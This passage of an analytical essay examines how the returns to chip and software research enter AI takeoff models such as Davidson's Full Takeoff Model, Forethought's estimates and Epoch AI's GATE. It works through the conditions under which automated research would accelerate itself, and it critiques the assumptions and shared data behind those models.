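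From this it estimates a probability of "very roughly" 65 percent that the loop accelerates without better software or more factories, provided that people do not hold it back through regulation or other means.

A 65 percent chance of exceeding the threshold of 1 is surprisingly low for an estimate of 4. If 4 is the median of a lognormal distribution, that probability implies that the middle two-thirds of the distribution runs from about 0.1 to about 150, which is an implausibly wide range for the returns to chip research.

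Forethought's 65 percent makes more sense if it reflects doubt about the method. If the true value probably lies within a factor of two of 4, there is about a 98 percent chance that it exceeds 1. Lowering that to 65 percent requires about a one-in-three chance that the whole calculation fails, for example because experiments cannot keep up with the thinking. Forethought does not break the figure down this way, but the previous section's evidence on experiments makes that much doubt reasonable.

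### GATE's hardware equation

GATE is a model of the world economy in which a single imaginary planner divides output among consumption, factories, chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner aims to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over time. GATE therefore calculates spending on hardware research, whereas Davidson assumes a growth rate for it. Higher returns to hardware research give the planner more reason to fund it.

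*GATE* uses the idea production function, with price-performance measured in operations per year per dollar and research measured in dollars per year. It starts with research spending of $100 billion per year. Epoch AI arrived at this figure by assuming that about 100 companies do significant chip research and that the second-largest budget is half of Intel's, the third-largest is a third of Intel's, and so on.

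The exponents come from two sources. Erdil and colleagues' study of the chess program Stockfish supplies a λ of 0.4, which Epoch AI chose because chess had by far the best data. Dividing 0.4 by Davidson's 5.2 gives a difficulty exponent β of 0.077. Epoch AI then multiplies λ by 0.35, on the assumption that a 1 percent larger budget buys only 0.35 percent more research labor. The default λ is therefore 0.14, and the value of r in the model is

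$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{0.14}{0.077} \approx 1.8$$

The last adjustment looks like a mistake, because Davidson's 5.2 already relates price-performance to dollars. If extra dollars bought little extra labor in the past, his estimate includes that effect, so cutting λ without also cutting β counts it twice. To keep r at 5.2 with a λ of 0.14, β would have to be 0.027.

The defaults also fit badly with history. At r = 1.8, research spending that grows 5.4 percent a year can sustain price-performance growth of only about 10 percent, whereas GATE starts at 27.5 percent. GATE applies its lower λ to steady growth as well as to sudden surges in spending, when a lower value could be justified because companies compete for the same engineers and pay rises.

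The next table shows how price-performance responds if research spending grows 17 percent a year. It starts from GATE's 27.5 percent and leaves out physical limits. All growth rates are continuous.

| λ | β | r | Growth after 20 years | Eventual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 82% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 56% | 88% |
| 0.14 | 0.027 | 5.2 | 37% | 88% |
| 0.14 (GATE's defaults) | 0.077 | 1.8 | 29% | 31% |

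With GATE's defaults, more than tripling the growth of research spending hardly speeds up chip progress. Most of the difference over the first 20 years comes from the low λ, which delays the response. The low r matters more later, because it limits how fast progress can get.

GATE's users can change both exponents, λ from 0.0625 to 1 and β from 0.01 to 1, so r can be anything from 0.06 to 100. This range lets users explore their own assumptions but doesn't indicate which values are likely.

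Even with the right value, r > 1 would not be the threshold in GATE, because AI does not enter its research equation directly. Instead, better chips automate more of the economy, which raises output and lets the planner spend more on research. If each doubling of price-performance raised the research budget by half a doubling, the threshold for r would be 2. Davidson's 5.2 exceeds that threshold, but GATE's default of 1.8 does not.

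Two other features weaken the effect of chip research. Hardware improvements apply only to newly bought chips, while software improvements also apply to existing ones. Progress also slows as price-performance nears a ceiling, which by default is 100,000 times the starting level, or about 17 doublings away. After half of those doublings, chips improve at half the speed they otherwise would.

That ceiling may be too high, because Epoch AI starts from the speed of NVIDIA's H100 on 16-bit numbers but calculates the ceiling from an energy limit for 4-bit numbers. By Epoch AI's own conversion, the limit for 16-bit numbers is about 17 times lower, which would remove four of the 17 doublings.

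### Models that take hardware progress as given

Some recent takeoff models have no parameter for returns to chip research. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model estimates how far software could improve with a fixed amount of computing power. A forecast of computing power is an input to both *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and coauthors, and the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's group released in late 2025.

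In such a model, chips improve at the same pace however many AI researchers work on them, which is equivalent to setting λ to zero for hardware. This assumption causes little error in a takeoff that lasts a year or two, because factories could not produce many of the better chips in time. Over ten years the error could be large. At r = 5.2, Davidson's surge in human research spending alone would improve price-performance 79-fold, compared with 13-fold if spending kept growing 5 percent a year.

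### One set of data behind all the values

| Model | Value of r | Research input | Range | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | 5.2 at the start, falling to 0 at physical limits | Chip industry's research spending to date, after inflation | 4.3 to 7.1 | Bloom and colleagues' spending data, which Davidson extended; Epoch AI's GPU prices |
| Forethought | About 5, adjusted to about 4 | The same, then only the thinking | None given; 65% chance of acceleration | Davidson's 5.2 |
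| *GATE* | 1.8, or 5.2 without the cut to λ | Yearly spending on hardware research | 0.06 to 100 | Davidson's 5.2; λ from chess software |
| *AI 2027*, AI Futures Model | None | None | None | Forecasts of computing power |

All the models that include a value measure output in operations per dollar. GATE counts the operations a chip performs in one year, while Davidson counts them over the chip's lifetime, but this difference does not affect r if all chips last equally long.

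Every value in the table therefore depends on Bloom and colleagues' count of research spending. The 2026 innovation-network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also takes its chip research data from the Bloom study, so its agreement with the 5.2 figure does not independently confirm it.

An error in the Bloom data would affect all of these models. If chip research had grown twice as fast as the study found, Davidson's r would be 2.6, Forethought's final figure would be about 2, and GATE's default would be 0.9. The innovation-network estimate would fall too, so the models would still seem to support one another.

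## Whether hardware and software research together cross the threshold

Better chips can run more AI researchers, who can work on both software and chips, and better software gets more research out of existing chips. Because each kind of progress helps the other, AI research could speed itself up even if neither field could do so alone.

### Why the returns add up

On a fixed computing budget, the amount of research AI can do is proportional to software quality (research output per operation) multiplied by price-performance. If each doubles once, the amount of research doubles twice.

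Suppose AI does all the research in both fields. Each doubling of cumulative research then brings r_S doublings of software and r_H doublings of price-performance, so the workforce doubles r_S + r_H times. Progress accelerates if

$$r_S + r_H > 1$$

For example, suppose r_S = 0.7, r_H = 0.6 and λ = 1. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before, so the workforce has to more than double for the next doubling to take less time.

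| What AI improves | Growth of the workforce per doubling of research | Length of the next doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1.62-fold | 1.23 |
| Chips only | 1.52-fold | 1.32 |
| Both | 2.46-fold | 0.81 |

The returns add up only because software and chips both enlarge the same workforce. Davidson and colleagues cover more complicated networks of research fields with a general rule, which Cunningham and colleagues also use. It puts the effect of each technology on every other into a matrix and asks whether the largest eigenvalue is above 1. For two fields, an equivalent matrix is

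$$\begin{pmatrix} r_S & r_S \\ r_H & r_H \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row gives the doublings of software that follow from one doubling of software (left) or of price-performance (right). The bottom row gives the doublings of price-performance that follow from each. The largest eigenvalue is the factor by which a mix of improvements grows on each pass through the loop, and here it equals r_S + r_H.

If better software helped only software research and better chips helped only chip research, the two off-diagonal entries would be zero, and the largest eigenvalue would be the larger of r_S and r_H. Help in only one direction wouldn't raise it either. If people did all the chip research, better chips would still run more AI software researchers, but progress would accelerate without further human effort only if r_S exceeded 1.

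### Adding the rest of the economy

AI can also earn money, which buys more chips. Davidson and colleagues include this and allow AI to do only part of the work in each sector. Growth becomes explosive in their model if

$$f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + \frac{f_A r_A}{\ell} > 1$$

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one sector, and ℓ is labor's share of national income. Each term is the number of further doublings of the AI workforce that one doubling causes through one route.

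| Route | Term | Value if AI does all the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces goods and services, and the income buys chips | f_Y | 1 |
| AI improves software | f_S r_S | 1 |
| AI improves chips | f_H r_H | 5 |
| AI improves technology in general, which raises income | f_A r_A / ℓ | 0.53 |

The first term has no r because it involves no discovery. If income doubles and the share spent on chips stays the same, AI companies can buy twice as many.

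The last term starts from Bloom and colleagues' figure of 0.32 for returns to research across the whole economy. Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated their analysis. Dividing by ℓ, which is 0.6, accounts for investment. When technology becomes 1 percent more productive, output first rises by 1 percent. Some of the extra output is invested in buildings and machines, which raise output again, until the total gain is 1.67 percent (1 ÷ 0.6).

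The r_H of 5 also comes from Bloom and colleagues, whose figure is for transistor counts. The r_S of 1 is roughly what Epoch AI found for chess programs. With these values, the same amount of automation matters five times as much in chip research as in software research.

### How much automation the condition requires

Suppose AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in the other three sectors. The sum is

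$$0.05 + 1 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 5 + \frac{0.05 \times 0.32}{0.6} \approx 1.33$$

Software brings the total exactly to the threshold. Everything else adds 0.33, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips.

The table shows how much of the work AI has to do for the sum to reach 1. Davidson and colleagues report the thresholds for r_H = 5, and the other columns repeat the calculation with lower returns. r_H falls from 5 to 3 if thinking makes up 60 percent of chip research and the amount of physical work stays fixed. It would fall further, to 1.5, if chip research had also grown twice as fast as the historical data show.

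| Where AI does the work | r_H = 5 | r_H = 3 | r_H = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip research only | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Chip and software research equally | 17% | 25% | 40% |
| All four sectors equally | 13% | 18% | 25% |
| Software research only | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

A lower r_H raises the automation thresholds less when other sectors also contribute. Cutting r_H from 5 to 1.5 more than triples the automation needed for chip research alone, but less than doubles the automation needed for all four sectors together. In the example where software research is fully automated, the sum falls from 1.33 at r_H = 5 to 1.23 at r_H = 3 and 1.15 at r_H = 1.5.

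That example is more sensitive to the returns to software. If r_S is 0.83, Epoch AI's actual estimate for chess, the sum is 1.16 at r_H = 5 but 0.98 at r_H = 1.5. A moderately lower r_S or a much lower r_H would not prevent acceleration by itself, but the two together could.

### The simulated date of a singularity

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5 percent elsewhere, it reaches a singularity within six years. If AI instead does 15 percent of the work in every sector, the singularity comes after 16 years, and at 20 percent it comes after 9. The 16-year and 9-year figures are from the paper's chart; its text swaps them.

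The singularity can come later even when the sum is higher. At 20 percent automation in every sector, the sum is 1.51, compared with 1.33 in the six-year case, but the singularity comes three years later. The likely reason is that automating all of software research speeds up software progress, which is already much faster than progress in chips or the economy.

The simulation keeps the returns constant however far the technology advances. It also uses investment rates that Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. Investment affects how soon AI gets more chips, but the condition for explosive growth doesn't include an investment rate. The 1.33 figure could therefore be right even if the six-year figure is badly wrong.

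### Estimates of the returns to software research

If r_S = 1, fully automating software research puts growth at the threshold for self-acceleration, so small differences in the estimate of r_S matter. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate of 0.83, which is only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists higher median estimates for other kinds of software: 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Each estimate relies on a single average growth rate for software efficiency. The 90 percent range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

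More recent estimates are also above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, while the innovation-network paper gives the range as 1.2 to 1.8. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realize.

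Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected allow a rough check. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Suppose a third of research spending goes to staff, whose numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, and the rest goes to computing. Research input then grows at a continuous rate of 110 percent a year:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2.5 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3.3 \approx 1.10$$

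Estimates of progress in AI software vary more. One estimate for the initial training of language models is that the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year, which gives an r of about 1.0 (ln 3 ÷ 1.10). A high estimate that covers all software techniques is tenfold a year, which gives about 2.1. Other researchers estimate only 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale, which gives about 0.4 and 0.8.

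If AI does all software research and that alone falls short of the threshold for self-acceleration, chip research has to make up the difference. The next table shows the share of chip research that AI would have to do, without counting income from the rest of the economy.

| r_S | r_H = 5 | r_H = 3 | r_H = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.83 | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Above 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

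The top row uses the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 for software. Even then, partially automating chip research is enough to cross the threshold at all three values of r_H. A software-only explosion therefore has much stricter requirements than a joint one, as Epoch AI also notes.

### Software estimates that assume no new chips

Many software estimates assume a fixed amount of computing, so they may be too low for a feedback loop that includes chips. Forethought put r_S at roughly 1 to 4 in 2025, then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Much past progress in software may have depended on researchers having more computing each year to test their ideas.

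Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments one at a time:

- They start from 1.4, the estimate for image recognition.
- They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the initial training, such as better prompting.
- They lower it to 3 because researchers with fixed hardware cannot run more experiments each year.
- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear whenever hardware reaches a new scale.
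- They lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030.

The cuts from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 1.7 adjust r_S for fixed hardware. Without them, and with the last cut kept at the same percentage, r_S would be about 2.8. That is probably too high for the joint loop, because the computing available for AI has recently grown much faster than chips have improved, as companies have also been spending more. A value between 1.2 and 2.8 would be consistent with the reasoning behind the cuts.

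### When software research needs chips for experiments

The condition assumes that fully automated software research grows in step with the AI workforce. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software adds researchers without adding chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which unlimited AI labor would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Better chips would raise that limit, just as more test equipment would raise the limit in chip research.

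Extending the sum rule shows how much this matters. Suppose r_S is 1 and experiments make up half of software research, with the same easy substitution as in the condition. Software progress would slow down if computing never grew, but each doubling of computing supports two doublings of software. The AI workforce therefore doubles three times for each doubling of computing, twice from software and once from the computing itself. The loop accelerates if each doubling of the workforce produces more than a third of a doubling of computing.

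In the example with 5 percent automation outside software, better chips and higher income return 0.327 of a doubling, just short of the 0.333 threshold. So the combination that produced a singularity in six years would not quite accelerate, though it would with 5.1 percent automation.

Even if software progress depended entirely on experiments, so that extra thinking was useless, the joint loop could still accelerate. Each doubling of computing would support one doubling of software, and the workforce would double twice. The loop would then have to return half a doubling of computing. If that came only from AI chip research, AI would have to do the following shares of it:

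| Experiments as a share of software research | r_H = 5 | r_H = 3 | r_H = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 11% | 22% |
| 100% | 10% | 17% | 33% |

Better chips would not solve this problem if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, as in Whitfill and Wu's less favorable estimate, because researchers would then use the chips to run bigger experiments instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow. Researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, but some techniques may work only at large scale.

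### How much 5 percent automation can contribute

Under this condition, a small automated share can keep adding to growth indefinitely. If AI does 5 percent of chip research tasks and people keep doing the other 95 percent, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers raises total research input by 41 percent (1,000^0.05 ≈ 1.41), and a millionfold increase doubles it.

If the tasks cannot easily replace one another, AI adds much less. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI on 5 percent of the tasks would raise research input by only 5 percent, or by 11 percent if people moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. A larger AI workforce would then add almost nothing to chip research. The same limit would apply to the 5 percent shares in the other sectors, so the sum would fall back to the 1 that software contributes.

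Davidson and colleagues reply that fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks. That is reasonable for AI that keeps getting more capable, but it changes what their example means. If some tasks are hard to replace, growth could not explode while AI stayed at 5 percent of chip research. AI would have to take over more and more of the work, including the tasks engineers now find hardest to hand over. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, say there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much they will hold back progress.

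### If returns fall as the technology improves

Ord's warning about returns at levels of technology nobody has reached applies to software as well as chips. Forethought accepts that r_S must fall to zero at the physical limits of software, but sees no good reason to expect those limits to be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. It points out that people are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, and that such AI will probably need far more computing to train than a human brain uses before adulthood.

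Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from that point. The midpoint, 11 orders, is about 37 doublings. The table shows how far each field improves before r_S + r_H drops below 1. It assumes that AI does all the research and that returns fall linearly to zero, from 1.2 for software and 3 for chips.

| Case | Doublings of software | Doublings of price-performance |
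|---|---|---|
| Software only | 6 | none |
| Both, with 7.6 doublings of chips left | 9 | 7 |
| Both, with 21 doublings of chips left | 15 | 19 |

With software alone, progress accelerates until software is about 70 times as good. Adding chips near the end of present silicon technology raises that to about 500 times, and chips improve more than 100-fold as well. Better chips therefore make acceleration last longer even when software alone can start it.

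Returns could also drop much sooner than the straight-line rule assumes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, describe growth spurts in which AI quickly improves one part of its software and then stalls because another part has not kept up. If code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency. They still consider a temporary acceleration important because it could change AI a great deal before it ended.

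### Applying human research records to AI

All the estimates of r come from fields where people did nearly all the research. Using them for AI assumes that a larger AI workforce would run into the same difficulties as a larger human one. AI might be much better at some kinds of research and nearly useless at others.

Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption when they calibrate their own model, and acknowledge that the differences between human and AI researchers are poorly understood. They therefore measure directly how much more research gets done when AI improves. They calculate that software research would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in a common index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports from engineers suggest that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since AI coding agents appeared.

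On these figures, the software loop is at about 60 percent of the threshold for self-acceleration (9 ÷ 15). If the sum rule applies, other routes would have to contribute the remaining 0.4. AI could provide that by doing 8 percent of chip research if r_H is 5, 13 percent if it is 3, or 27 percent if it is 1.5.

The 9 percent is a back-of-the-envelope figure, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. But it is based on AI's actual effect on research, and Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that this effect has been growing. A comparable measurement for chip companies would show whether AI is anywhere near the 8 percent. That measurement should count only work that leads to better chips, so it would be lower than the share of engineers who use AI tools.

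### When better chips would arrive

Better hardware usually takes years to arrive, as Chan and colleagues note, so a six-year explosion would leave time for only a few rounds of the chip loop at its present pace. This delay does not change the threshold, but until the first better chips arrived, progress would depend on software alone. With λ = 1, each doubling of software would take 15 percent longer than the last at r_S = 0.83, and 11 percent less time at r_S = 1.2. In the first case, progress would slow until new chips came into use and then might speed up again.

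Davidson and Halperin have since co-written papers that put software first for this reason. Chan and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by software alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave the wider economic loops out of their calibration, partly because those loops would be slower. The r_H of 5 may therefore matter most for whether acceleration continues after the first few years.

### The joint probability

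Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly a 75 percent chance that software and chip technology together could produce accelerating progress, compared with 65 percent for chip technology alone. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that software progress would accelerate at first after full automation.

If success in chips and success in software were independent, the chance that at least one loop would accelerate alone would be 86 percent:

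$$1 - 0.35 \times 0.40 = 0.86$$

The joint probability should be higher still, because the two loops can accelerate together even when neither does so alone. A figure of 75 percent makes sense only if the loops tend to fail for the same reasons. For example, AI might be poor at original research, or slow experiments might hold back both fields. Better chips would help little with the first problem. They would speed up software experiments, which run on chips, but would not shorten the weeks a test wafer spends in a factory.
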